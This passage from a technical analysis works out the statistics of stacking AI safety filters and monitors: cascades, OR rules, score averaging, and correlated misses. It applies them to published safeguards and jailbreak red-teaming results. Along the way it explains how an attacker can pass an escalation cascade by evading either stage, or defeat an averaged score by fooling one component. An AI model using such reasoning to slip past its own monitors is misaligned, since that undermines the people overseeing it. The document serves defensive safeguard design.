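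The variance of a single filter, θ(x)(1 − θ(x)), does not appear in the joint miss probability of a pair, but it is the upper limit on c(x), the covariance between two filters from the same process. This limit is largest, at 0.25, when θ(x) = 0.5, and it is zero when θ(x) is 0 or 1. Shared training can therefore add most to the joint miss rate on inputs of intermediate difficulty, and it adds nothing on inputs that every filter from the process misses.

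### Adding more filters of one kind

If k filters come from one process with independent training draws, the probability that all of them miss a harmful input x is θ(x)ᵏ, where θ(x) is the probability that one such filter misses it. The expected joint miss rate is the average of θ(x)ᵏ over harmful inputs. As k grows, θ(x)ᵏ goes to zero unless θ(x) is 1, so the joint miss rate approaches the share of harmful inputs that every filter from the process misses.

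The next table compares three invented populations of harmful inputs. The mean miss rate of a single filter is 10.5% in each.

| Number of filters | θ = 0.105 on all inputs | θ = 0.05 on 90%, 0.6 on 10% | θ = 0.05 on 90%, 0.5 on 8%, 1 on 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.78% | 2.25% |
| 10 | about 0.00000002% | 0.06% | 2.01% |
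| Limit | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The last two populations are hard to tell apart by testing two filters, since their joint miss rates are 3.8% and 4.2%. With ten filters, the joint miss rates differ by a factor of more than thirty. In the last population, a new seed or a new sample of training data from the same process will never help with the remaining 2%. The developer needs a different kind of filter or has to change the process to cover those inputs.

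The miss rate under majority voting approaches a higher limit, as Eckhardt and Lee showed. With many independent draws, a majority vote fails on every input where θ exceeds 0.5, and on half of those where θ is exactly 0.5. In the middle population, a majority vote among five filters misses 6.9% of harmful inputs, but the miss rate rises towards 10% as the developer adds filters, because most filters miss the hard inputs.

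Filters that share a training set also have a higher floor than filters with independently drawn training sets. Suppose a training set contains no examples in some language, and every filter trained on it misses harmful prompts in that language. Training more filters on the same data cannot fix this, even if other training sets would have included the language, making θ well below 1 for these prompts.

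### Splitting the training data

A developer could split the training data in two and train each filter on its own half. If this makes the training draws independent, the shared-training term disappears. The difficulty term remains and may grow, because each filter trains on half as many examples and so misses more.

Suppose that halving the data in the two-filter example raises θ from 0.05 to 0.07 on the easier inputs and from 0.6 to 0.75 on the hard ones. Each filter's mean miss rate rises from 10.5% to 13.8%. The joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.07² + 0.1 × 0.75², or 6.1%, compared with 7.2% for filters that share all the data. The table separates the two groups of inputs.

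| Joint misses per 1,000 harmful inputs | 900 easier inputs | 100 hard inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data, correlation 0.5 | 23.6 | 48.0 | 71.6 |
| Separate halves | 4.4 | 56.3 | 60.7 |

All of the improvement comes from the easier inputs. On hard inputs the joint miss rate rises from 48% to 56%, because the loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit of independence. An attacker who knew which inputs were hard and sent only those would get through more often after the split.

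If θ on the easier inputs stays at 0.07, splitting the training data no longer lowers the joint miss rate once θ on the hard inputs passes about 0.82. This would not be apparent from the miss correlation φ, which, calculated over all inputs and training draws, is about 0.64 with shared data and 0.35 with separate halves. If θ on the hard inputs rises to 0.85, φ is still only 0.43, but the joint miss rate is 7.7%, higher than before the split.

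Popov and Littlewood discuss a similar choice for test suites. If tests are hard to write but easy to run, developers can run both suites on both programs instead of one suite on each. They conclude that the longer shared test gives a more reliable system even though it makes the programs more alike. This must be true in their basic model, where repairs are perfect, because each program loses all the faults that its own suite would have exposed, and perhaps others. It need not be true for filters, because additional training data can make a filter miss an input that it would otherwise have caught. Whether to share or split the training data therefore depends on how much accuracy each filter loses when trained on half of it, which a developer can measure on labelled inputs.

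For simplicity, the example assumes that both filters have the same difficulty function, which takes only two values, and that shared data produces the same correlation at every input. It also assumes that the harmful inputs do not change in response to the filters. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which may rise if each filter learns from fewer benign examples.

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that using separate halves of the data makes the training draws independent. The two filters may still start from the same pretrained model, and the same annotators may have labelled both halves. If these influences leave a correlation of more than about 0.14 at each input, splitting the data raises the joint miss rate.

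## How the formula changes in a cascade

The formulas so far assume that every filter checks every harmful input. In a cascade, each filter determines which inputs the next one receives, so a later filter's miss rate depends on its position. In an escalation cascade, correlated misses reduce the harm that gets through.

### Rejection cascades and conditional miss rates

A harmful input gets through a rejection cascade if filter 1 misses it, filter 2 also misses it, and so on to the last filter. The joint miss rate is therefore a chain of probabilities:

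joint miss rate = P(m₁ = 1) × P(m₂ = 1 | m₁ = 1) × P(m₃ = 1 | m₁ = m₂ = 1) × …

Each factor from filter 2 onwards is that filter's conditional miss rate, the share it lets through of the harmful inputs that reach it. The product is exact and does not assume that the filters miss independently. Filter 2's conditional miss rate is p₂ + Cov(m₁, m₂)/p₁, which exceeds p₂ whenever the two filters' misses are positively correlated.

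In the running example at φ = 0.3, filter A misses 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts. Filter B receives those 100 and misses 37, a conditional miss rate of 37%. B would miss only 10% of all harmful prompts, but the ones that reach it are unusually hard. An engineer who measured B only on those prompts might wrongly conclude that it is a poor filter.

The chain also shows that, if the three filters in each stack are interchangeable, stacks P and Q differ only at filter 3. In both stacks, filter 1 misses 8.67% of harmful inputs, and filter 2 misses 31% of those that reach it. Filter 3 misses none of the remaining harmful inputs in P and 75% of them in Q.

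Reversing the order of two filters changes the factors but not their product, provided that neither filter alters the input. Suppose the filters miss 5% and 20% of harmful inputs, and both miss 3.7%. The joint miss rate is 5% × 74% if the better filter runs first and 20% × 18.5% if the worse one does, where the second factor is the second filter's miss rate on harmful inputs that the first missed.

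Overlap lowers a later filter's false alarm rate. In the earlier example, two filters each flag 50 of 10,000 benign prompts, including 10 that both flag. The later filter receives the 9,950 benign prompts that the first did not flag and flags 40 of them, a rate of 0.40% instead of 0.50%. A filter placed last therefore appears worse at catching harm and slightly better at avoiding false alarms than when tested alone.

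Order does affect the computing cost. Let c_A and c_B be the cost of running each filter on one input, and let g_A and g_B be the shares of all traffic that each would flag. The average cost per input is

c_A + (1 − g_A)c_B with A in front,

c_B + (1 − g_B)c_A with B in front.

A should go first if it flags more traffic per unit of computation than B does, that is, if g_A/c_A > g_B/c_B. The saving is small, though, because nearly all traffic is benign. If A flags 0.5% of traffic, B still has to process the other 99.5%.

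### Escalation cascades reverse the sign

An escalation cascade uses much less compute because the second filter processes only what the first one flags. In the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, which processed about 10% of traffic. The first stage should therefore account for (1/3) / (1/3 + 0.1), or 77%, of the total compute, which matches the share they report.

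The price is that harm gets through if either stage misses it. The cascade's miss indicator, 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂), multiplies out to m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂. Averaging over harmful inputs gives

miss rate = p₁ + p₂ − joint miss rate

= p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ − φ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

The covariance term is the same as under the OR rule, but with a minus sign. In the running example, the miss rate is 0.19 − 0.09φ. It is 19% if the misses are independent, 16.3% at φ = 0.3 and 10% if they overlap completely.

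False alarms follow the reverse pattern. An escalation cascade raises a false alarm only if both filters flag a benign input, so overlap between their false alarms increases the total, whereas it reduces the total under the OR rule. The table compares the two designs using invented data in which each filter flags 0.5% of benign prompts. "Partial overlap" means that φ = 0.3 for misses and that the filters share 10 false alarms.

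| | Independent errors | Partial overlap | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses per 1,000 harmful prompts, OR rule | 10 | 37 | 100 |
| Misses per 1,000 harmful prompts, escalation cascade | 190 | 163 | 100 |
| False alarms per 10,000 benign prompts, OR rule | 99.75 | 90 | 50 |
| False alarms per 10,000 benign prompts, escalation cascade | 0.25 | 10 | 50 |

The misses of the two designs always add up to 200, the sum of the filters' separate misses, and their false alarms always add up to 100. When overlap between the filters' errors adds errors to one design, it removes the same number from the other.

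The multiplication argument therefore applies to an escalation cascade's false alarms. Multiplying two false alarm rates of 0.5% predicts one refusal in 40,000 benign prompts, but if the stages share 10 false alarms in 10,000 benign prompts, the true rate is one in 1,000, or 40 times higher. A developer who relies on a second stage to clear the first stage's false alarms needs to know whether both stages react to the same innocent material, such as a student's questions about viruses.

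The miss rate is much less sensitive to correlation in a cascade. It is at least the larger of p₁ and p₂ and at most their sum. If the first stage misses 1% of harmful inputs and the second misses 10%, the cascade misses between 10% and 11%, however their misses overlap. This is why developers set the first threshold so low. Losses still accumulate over many stages. If each of ten stages catches 99% of the harmful inputs that reach it, the cascade catches only about 90%.

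With fixed thresholds, adding another stage to an escalation cascade cannot reduce misses, but it can reduce false alarms. Developers can then lower the thresholds and catch more harm for the same number of refusals.

### Adding a separate blocking filter

Many deployed systems combine an escalation cascade with a filter that can block on its own. Let filter A escalate to filter B, and let filter C judge every input separately. A harmful input gets through if C misses it and at least one of A and B misses it. The miss indicator is (m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂)m₃, with C as filter 3, so

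miss rate = q₁₃ + q₂₃ − q₁₂₃,

where q₁₃ is the joint miss rate of A and C, q₂₃ that of B and C, and q₁₂₃ that of all three. The next table gives the result for invented filters that each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts.

| How the misses overlap | Harmful prompts that get through |
|---|---|
| All three filters miss independently | 19 |
| A and B miss the same prompts, C misses independently | 10 |
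| B and C miss the same prompts, A misses independently | 100 |
| All three filters miss the same prompts | 100 |

Overlap between A's misses and B's helps. But if B and C miss the same prompts, the system lets through 100, as many as C would alone, so the cascade from A to B adds nothing. A developer would therefore want A and B to miss similar prompts and C to miss different ones. If every pair has φ = 0.3, anywhere from 37 to 74 prompts can get through, because the pairwise correlations do not determine how often all three miss together.

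### Published safeguards

The same algebra applies to the safeguards that several developers have published. In the table below, the rows for the two OpenAI systems include the model's own refusals as a separate blocking filter, while the other rows cover only the classifiers, probes and judges.

| System | A harmful exchange gets through if |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier pair of classifiers | the prompt classifier and the answer classifier both miss it |
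| Two-stage system of Cunningham and colleagues | either stage misses it |
| Final system of Cunningham and colleagues | the probe does not escalate it, or the weighted average is too low |
| Probe and judge of Kramár and colleagues | the probe's score is low, or it is intermediate and the judge misses |
| ChatGPT agent | the model complies, and either the topic classifier or the reasoning monitor misses it |
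| GPT-6 Astra | the model complies, and either all the topic classifiers miss it or the reasoning model does |

ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI system that browses the web and runs software for its users, has two tiers of protection against biological misuse. A fast topic classifier decides whether a conversation concerns biology, and a reasoning model then judges whether the content is dangerous. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives each tier's recall (the share of relevant content that it flags) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct). The topic classifier has a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. The reasoning model has a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%.

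These figures imply miss rates of 4.0% and 16.2%. If both had been measured on the same harmful conversations, the escalation formula would put the combined miss rate between 16.2% and 20.2%. However, OpenAI tested the topic classifier on content resembling ordinary traffic, where it only had to recognise biology. It tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately difficult examples, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) that an earlier version had missed. The range therefore doesn't estimate how the system performs in use.

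Precision, unlike a false alarm rate, depends on how much of the test set is harmful. For every 100 harmful examples in its test set, the reasoning monitor raised about 84 correct flags and 46 false ones. A false flag from the topic classifier only wastes computing time, but one from the reasoning monitor can block a legitimate answer.

OpenAI writes that an attacker would have to get past the model's refusals and every layer of system protection. The algebra suggests that this overstates what the two tiers add, because content that evades the topic classifier on a given scan never reaches the reasoning monitor. Evading either tier is therefore enough to pass that scan. But the system scans user messages, tool calls and the final answer separately, and an attack has to get past every scan. Testers from the research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the system and found three vulnerabilities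 that got past some layers but not all. They warned that its heavy reliance on monitoring during reasoning and tool use could be a single point of failure.

In this design, the model's refusals act as the separate blocking filter. On challenging prompts from biologists who tried to break the safeguards, the model alone gave a safe response 87.9% of the time, leaving 12.1% for the two tiers to catch. The tiers' miss rate on those remaining prompts determines the system's miss rate, but it cannot be calculated from the separate test results.

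If GPT-6 Astra's first tier has two topic classifiers, with miss indicators t₁ and t₂, and its reasoning model has miss indicator r, the miss indicator of the two tiers together is

t₁t₂ + r − t₁t₂r.

Adding topic classifiers can shrink t₁t₂, but the cascade's overall miss rate cannot fall below the reasoning model's own miss rate. In some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations. When one of them reacts, the system pauses the answer and blocks it only if a separate check confirms the danger, so this is also an escalation.

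OpenAI introduced these activation classifiers with the GPT-5.6 family. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and that they can inconvenience benign users. This figure doesn't give the miss rate, because it doesn't show how much harmful activity still got through.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a safeguarded configuration of Astra on requests with known labels. According to OpenAI, this configuration failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 33.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also blocked 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. These figures count an evasive answer as a refusal. SecureBio had noted in its test of Sol that the answers a system gives can vary considerably in risk.

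A monitor that works alongside an agent must also flag a harmful action before the action is complete. OpenAI also monitors Astra for actions that the user did not ask for, and the monitor can pause or end a conversation. But it runs asynchronously, so a harmful action may be complete before it intervenes. A late flag counts as a miss for that action, even if it prevents the next one.

Anthropic's systems allow a comparison between designs. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to search for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on most forbidden questions in a domain. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The exchange classifier in the table is a single filter that reads the prompt and the model's answer together.

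| System | Rule | Computing cost relative to the earlier system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | OR | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Single filter | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | Escalation | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | Escalation to a weighted average | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

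The single exchange classifier had fewer vulnerabilities per query than the pair under the OR rule, so a filter's input may matter more than the number of filters. The two-stage system had almost the same rate as the exchange classifier, at about 0.009 vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The escalation formula predicts this if the first stage misses few attacks that the second would have caught. But the counts are very small, the classifiers were different models, and the number of successful strategies is not a miss rate. Cunningham and colleagues also don't report the first stage's recall.

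Cunningham and colleagues also tested a cascade from a probe to a classifier on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers. It let through fewer attacks than the classifier alone, which a plain escalation cascade with the same thresholds could never do. This was possible because the system averages the two scores for escalated exchanges, and because they set each system's threshold to give the same refusal rate on WildChat.

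Kramár and colleagues' probe and judge fall between the two kinds of cascade. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probe passes 4% of harmful inputs outright, blocks 56% and sends 40% to the judge, which misses 10% of those it receives. The system misses 4% + 0.4 × 10% = 8% of harmful inputs. Raising the upper threshold until the probe never blocks on its own makes the system an escalation cascade, and lowering the lower threshold until the probe never passes anything on its own makes it a rejection cascade.

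### Training a later filter on earlier misses

In a rejection cascade, filter 2 matters only on harmful inputs that filter 1 misses, so a developer might train it on those. The covariance of the two filters' misses is

Cov(m₁, m₂) = p₁ × [P(m₂ = 1 | m₁ = 1) − p₂].

The miss correlation is negative if filter B catches a larger share of filter A's misses than of harmful inputs in general. Suppose a specialised version of filter B misses 20 of the 100 prompts that A misses and 360 of the other 900. Alone, it misses 38% of the prompts, far worse than the ordinary version's 10%. But only 20 prompts get past both filters, compared with 37 for the ordinary version at φ = 0.3. The miss correlation for the specialised version is about −0.12.

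Viola and Jones used this kind of training for their 2001 face detector. They trained each new stage on images without faces that the earlier stages had wrongly accepted. Their detector is an escalation cascade in which a face is the target, so the method made the stages' false alarms overlap less. The equivalent for safety filters is to train a second stage on benign conversations that the first stage escalated. A first stage that escalates 10% of traffic produces plenty of these examples continuously.

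Harmful examples that a filter misses are much scarcer, and a better stack leaves fewer of them for training the next filter. If a developer has 10,000 labelled harmful prompts and filter A misses 10% of them, filter B has 1,000 to train on. If 3.7% of the 10,000 get past both, a third filter has 370. If A instead misses only 1%, B has 100.

Those examples are also less reliable than the original set. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 prompts are benign but mislabeled as harmful, and every filter correctly passes them. They make up 0.5% of the full set, but 5% of filter B's training examples and 13.5% of the third filter's. The later filters would increasingly learn to block harmless prompts. Developers should also collect the misses from prompts that filter A did not train on, because a filter usually makes fewer errors on its training data, and those errors may not resemble the ones it makes on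 new attacks.

Automated attacks could supply more examples, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest using them to improve training data. They trained both stages of their system with the same standard procedure instead of specialising the second. Similar training tends to make the stages miss the same attacks, which helps limit misses in an escalation cascade, but it may also make them raise the same false alarms.

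Specialisation has a further risk in a rejection cascade. The specialised filter B misses 40% of the prompts that A catches, so it offers little protection if A fails or an attacker learns to disguise those prompts from A. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite McKenzie and colleagues, who defeated a pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages one after another.

### Layers that alter the input

All of these formulas assume that a filter's verdict on an input is the same wherever the filter stands. This fails if an earlier layer rewrites the prompt. Let r(x) be the text that the first layer passes on when it receives x. The rejection cascade then lets x through if

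m₁(x) · m₂(r(x)) = 1.

The identity still holds if filter 2's miss rate and φ are both measured on the rewritten prompts. But these numbers apply only to one order of the layers. If filter 2 runs first, it classifies x instead of r(x), and its output may differ.

Rewriting can even make an OR stack worse. A layer that never blocks but changes some characters in every prompt may break a carefully worded attack, but it may also disguise a word that the next filter would have recognised. Suppose that filter misses 100 of 1,000 original harmful prompts. If rewriting lets it catch 40 of those but makes it miss 60 that it would otherwise have caught, it now misses 120. Whether more harm results depends on how the model responds to the altered prompts.

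Layers that change how the model generates its answer cause a similar problem. The refusal-encouraging system prompt that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested does not classify the input, so it has no miss indicator of its own. One can only check whether the model's answer is harmful when the prompt is in place. A filter that judges answers will also receive different answers after the change, so its earlier test results may not apply.

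The model can give different answers to the same prompt under the same settings. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same 700 prompts a second time, 6.3% of the responses changed, although the model was set to always choose the most likely next token. They attribute this to near-ties between tokens, which small differences in the computer's arithmetic can decide either way. Whether the whole system misses is then partly a matter of chance. For such a system, the identity holds only for outcomes from the same run, and combining results from separate runs of each layer can give the wrong joint miss rate.

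## Averaging scores against letting any filter block

The four Anthropic systems in the last comparison had different refusal rates, so some of the difference in their vulnerability counts may come from their thresholds. A fairer comparison of combining rules fixes the false alarm rate of the whole system and counts the harmful inputs each rule misses.

The case for the OR rule is weaker when the total false alarm rate is fixed, because adding a filter can then increase misses. The existing filters must block less to make room for the new one's false alarms. Adding a filter never increases misses if the existing filters keep their thresholds.

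### One false alarm rate for the whole stack

Suppose a developer accepts a total false alarm rate of α, and k filters raise false alarms independently. If every filter has the same false alarm rate, that rate can be at most 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k), or roughly α/k. For a total of 1%, the limit is about 0.5% per filter with two filters and 0.1% with ten.

In an invented example, each filter's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for benign inputs and 2 for harmful ones. Different filters' scores are independent within each class. The total false alarm rate is 1%. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

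- A single filter needs a threshold of 2.33. It misses a share Φ(2.33 − 2) of harmful inputs, or 63%.
- Two filters under the OR rule each need a threshold of 2.57. Each now misses 72%, and both miss 0.72², or about 51%.
- The average of two scores has a standard deviation of only 0.71, so its threshold falls to 1.64. The harmful mean is still 2, and the average misses 31%.

Even an escalation cascade, which blocks only when both filters flag an input, does better than the OR rule here. Each filter may flag 10% of benign inputs, which lowers its threshold to 1.28. Each then misses 24% of harmful inputs, and the cascade misses 42%.

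### Harm that only one filter recognises

Suppose that filter A scores one kind of harm at mean 4, while filter B gives it the same scores as benign inputs, with mean 0. Under the OR rule, A misses 7.7% of this harm at its stricter threshold and B catches almost none of what A misses, so the stack misses about 8%. The averaged score again has a mean of 2, so averaging misses 31%, as before. Filter A alone would do best, missing 4.7%.

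The next table extends both cases to larger stacks, still with 1% false alarms in total.

| Number of filters | OR rule, all filters at mean 2 | Average, all filters at mean 2 | OR rule, one at mean 4 and the rest at 0 | Average, one at mean 4 and the rest at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 8% | 31% |
| 3 | 44% | 13% | 10% | 51% |
| 5 | 35% | 1.6% | 13% | 70% |
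| 10 | 23% | 0.003% | 18% | 86% |

Averaging works better when the filters all respond to the same harm but make different random errors, while the OR rule works better when they recognise different harms. The advantage shifts gradually from one rule to the other. For example, if two filters give a harm mean scores of 3 and 1, the OR rule misses 32% of cases and averaging misses 31%.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, explains this. At a given false alarm rate, the best rule blocks the inputs with the highest likelihood ratio, the probability density of their scores under harm divided by the density under benign use. If both filters score harm at mean 2, the ratio is

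exp(2s₁ + 2s₂ − 4),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two scores. It depends only on their sum, so no rule can beat averaging. If instead half of the harm puts filter A at mean 4 and B at 0, and the other half does the reverse, the ratio is

½ [exp(4s₁ − 8) + exp(4s₂ − 8)].

The larger score dominates this sum, so the best rule is close to the OR rule with a common threshold, which blocks based on the highest score alone.

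Real traffic presumably contains both kinds of harm. In the two-filter example, the OR rule misses fewer harmful inputs than averaging if more than about 47% of those inputs are ones that only one filter recognises. A developer rarely knows this share in advance, and attackers can change it.

Averaging does worst when an attack pushes one filter's score below that of ordinary traffic. Suppose an attacker disguises requests so that filter B's mean score is −2, while filter A's stays at 4. The OR rule still misses 8% of them, but the average now misses 82%, because B's low score cancels much of A's high one.

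Adding a useless filter makes both rules worse. If filter A gives all harmful traffic a mean score of 2 and filter B scores it like benign traffic, A alone misses 63% of it, the OR stack misses 71% and the average misses 82%. *Hybrid Fusion for Biometrics Combining Score level and Decision level Fusion* warns that combining yes-or-no decisions with AND or OR rules risks making a system worse when its members differ greatly in performance. A developer can limit the damage by giving the better filter most of the false alarm allowance in an OR stack, or most of the weight in an average.

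### Correlation in harmful and benign scores

If two filters' scores have a correlation of 0.5 in both classes, their average misses 51% of harmful inputs, compared with 31% if the scores are independent. The increase comes from the covariance term in Ueda and Nakano's formula, applied here to scores across inputs. The variance of the average is half the members' variance plus half their covariance, or 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, compared with 0.5 for independent scores. The larger variance raises the threshold to 2.01, while the mean score of harmful inputs stays the same.

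The variance has grown by a factor of 1.5, but the miss rate is not proportional to variance. If both filters give harmful content a mean score of 4, a correlation of 0.5 raises the average's miss rate from 0.04% to 1.1%, about 25 times. It raises the OR stack's miss rate from 0.6% to 2.1%, less than four times. Averaging still misses less, but its squared error is a poor measure of how much correlation degrades a system that has to block or pass.

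Which scores are correlated also matters. The table again uses a harmful mean of 2 and adds the rule that both filters must flag.

| Scores with a correlation of 0.5 | Either filter can block (OR rule) | Both must flag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 42% | 31% |
| Harmful inputs only | 58% | 36% | 34% |
| Benign inputs only | 51% | 62% | 51% |
| Both | 57% | 55% | 51% |

As in the formulas for cascades, correlation on harmful inputs increases misses under the OR rule and reduces them when both filters must flag. Correlation on benign inputs has the opposite effects. Overlapping false alarms let the OR rule use slightly lower thresholds, which reduces its misses from 51.5% to 50.6%, but they force the rule that requires both flags to use much higher ones. Correlation harms averaging almost entirely through benign inputs, where it makes high average scores more common and so raises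 the threshold.

An OR stack therefore works best when dependence between the filters is negative on harmful inputs and positive on benign ones. The opposite holds for a rule that blocks only when every filter flags the input. Venkataramani and Vijaya Kumar (2006) study this choice of rule for biometric verification in *Role of Statistical Dependence Between Classifier Scores in Determining the Best Decision*. The AND rule in that literature corresponds to an OR stack of filters.

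Majority voting lies between these two rules. With three independent filters at mean 2 and 1% total false alarms, a majority vote misses 26%, compared with 13% for the average, 30% if all three must flag and 44% for the OR rule. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues studied majority votes among dependent classifiers and found that dependence can make the vote much more accurate than the individual classifiers, but that the relationship between dependence and the vote's accuracy is "ambivalent". In their synthetic experiment, negative dependence was generally preferable.

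### Maximum, median and average

*Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification* (Tumer and Ghosh, 1999) compares averaging with combiners based on order statistics, which pick one score by rank, such as the maximum, median or minimum.

Their analysis starts from classifiers that estimate the probability of each class. At the best possible decision boundary, the true probabilities of the two leading classes are equal. An actual classifier's estimates contain errors ε₁ and ε₂, so they are equal at a slightly different place, at a distance

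b = (ε₁ − ε₂)/s

from the best boundary, where s is the difference between the slopes of the two probability curves. Inputs between the two boundaries receive the wrong class, and this adds an error of about ½sb², the area of a thin triangle. For unbiased classifiers, the expected added error is therefore proportional to the variance of b, and a combiner helps by reducing that variance.

For the average of N classifiers with error correlation δ, the added error falls to

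[1 + δ(N − 1)]/N

of its original value. This is the variance and covariance part of Ueda and Nakano's formula, divided by the variance of one member. For the order statistics, Tumer and Ghosh take the factors from standard tables, assuming independent and normally distributed errors.

| Classifiers (N) | Average, δ = 0 | Average, δ = 0.5 | Median | Maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
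| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

When errors are independent, taking the maximum score removes less of the added error than averaging does. With ten classifiers, the maximum leaves more than three times as much added error as the average. Tumer and Ghosh also note that a single classifier that repeatedly gives high values can spoil the maximum.

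The last column applies to Tumer and Ghosh's maximum combiner, not to OR stacks. This combiner takes the maximum separately for each class and then chooses the class with the higher result. Unlike an OR stack, it can let one filter's confident pass override another's flag. Suppose two filters estimate the probability of harm as 0.9 and 0.05. Their estimates for "benign" are 0.1 and 0.95, so the maximum combiner compares 0.9 with 0.95 and passes the input. An OR stack with thresholds of 0.5 would block it.

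When each filter's two estimates add up to 1, the maximum combiner flags an input if the highest and lowest estimates of harm sum to more than 1. With two filters, this is the same as averaging. The factor of 0.68 in the table differs from 0.50 because Tumer and Ghosh treat the errors in the two class outputs as independent. They also weigh both kinds of error equally, and their theory applies only near the best boundary. A filter with a false alarm rate of 0.1% may operate far from that boundary.

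Their experiments show the effect of correlation more directly. They trained neural networks to identify four underwater objects from sonar signals, using two sets of features computed from the same recordings. One type of network, the multilayer perceptron, had an error rate of 7.47% on the first feature set. Two of these networks from separate training runs had an error correlation of 0.89, and averaging seven such networks reduced the error only to 7.11%.

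Training networks on different feature sets helped under both averaging and the maximum, but neither rule was always better. Perceptrons trained on different feature sets had an error correlation of −0.06. Combining three of them gave an error of 5.21% with averaging and 4.37% with the maximum. With seven, the errors were 4.20% and 4.13%. Seven radial basis function networks from both feature sets had an error of 3.42% with averaging and 4.70% with the maximum. For safety filters, the nearest equivalent to a second feature set might be a probe on the model's activations, used alongside a classifier that reads the text.

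Mixing types of network could also increase the error. On a breast cancer data set, radial basis function networks made about twice as many errors as perceptrons. Averaging seven perceptrons gave an error of 0.60%, but averaging a mixture of the two types gave 0.86%.

### Kuncheva's comparison of six rules

Kuncheva (2002), in *A theoretical study on six classifier fusion strategies*, derived error rates for the minimum, maximum, average, median, majority vote and "oracle". According to Termenón's (2012) slides on the study, *Special Session on Random Forest and Ensembles*, it assumes that there are two classes and that each classifier estimates the probability of the correct one as p plus a random error, where p is above 0.5. It also assumes that the errors are independent and follow either a normal or a uniform distribution.

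With normal errors, the average, median and majority vote performed about equally well. Kuncheva did not solve the minimum and maximum for that case. With uniform errors the rules differed considerably, especially in larger groups, and the minimum and maximum (which are identical for two classes) beat the average. Both rules depend on the midpoint between the highest and lowest estimates. For nine uniform errors, this midpoint has about half the variance of the mean, because a uniform distribution has hard limits and the extremes tend to fall close to them.

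The oracle, which is correct if at least one classifier is correct, did best. No one can build it, since it requires knowing the right answer, but an OR stack behaves exactly like it on harmful inputs. On benign inputs, the stack is right only if every filter is right. The oracle's error rate therefore reflects the OR rule's reduction in missed harmful inputs but not its increase in wrongly blocked benign ones.

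An earlier experiment by Alkoot and Kittler found that the minimum and maximum went from best to worst as the errors grew. In a slide deck, Termenón attributes the difference from Kuncheva's result to clipping, since Alkoot and Kittler kept every estimate between 0 and 1 and Kuncheva did not. Safety filters often produce scores between 0 and 1, so Kuncheva's ranking may not hold for them when errors are large. Termenón also calls independence the most restrictive assumption and "admittedly unrealistic", since some inputs are hard for all classifiers.

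### Combining the scores of guard models

Cunningham and colleagues' final system, which has been deployed, averages two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. If both scores lie between 0 and 1, neither component can contribute more than its weight. With a hypothetical refusal threshold of 0.6, even a probe score of 1 would lead to a refusal only if the classifier's score exceeded 0.11. A low score from one component can therefore prevent a refusal even when the other's score is high. This protects benign requests from a single filter's mistake, but it also helps an attacker who can fool one component completely.

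Averaging requires scores on a common scale. Guard models, language models trained to classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, can make equally good decisions and still score on different scales. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares several of them using F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The new model LLaDA-Guard had an F1 of 84.91 out of 100, WildGuard 84.83 and Qwen3Guard 82.75. But WildGuard and Qwen3Guard ranked worse on two measures of how reliable their probabilities are. One of them, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which is the same error that appears in Krogh and Vedelsby's identity.

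Averaging can lose much of its benefit when filters score on different scales. If all of filter B's scores in the first example are multiplied by 3, B still ranks inputs the same way and still misses 63% on its own. The OR stack still misses 51%, because each filter has its own threshold. But B's scores now dominate the plain average, which misses 42% instead of 31%.

A common remedy is z-score normalisation, which subtracts a filter's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. In *Decision-Level Fusion Strategies for Correlated Biometric Classifiers*, Veeramachaneni and colleagues compared a normalised average with a method that chooses each classifier's threshold and the decision rule together. They report that their method performed well against this average on correlated classifiers, with both synthetic normal scores and real biometric data. So a rule based on verdicts need not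 perform worse than an average if the developer tunes its thresholds for the whole system.

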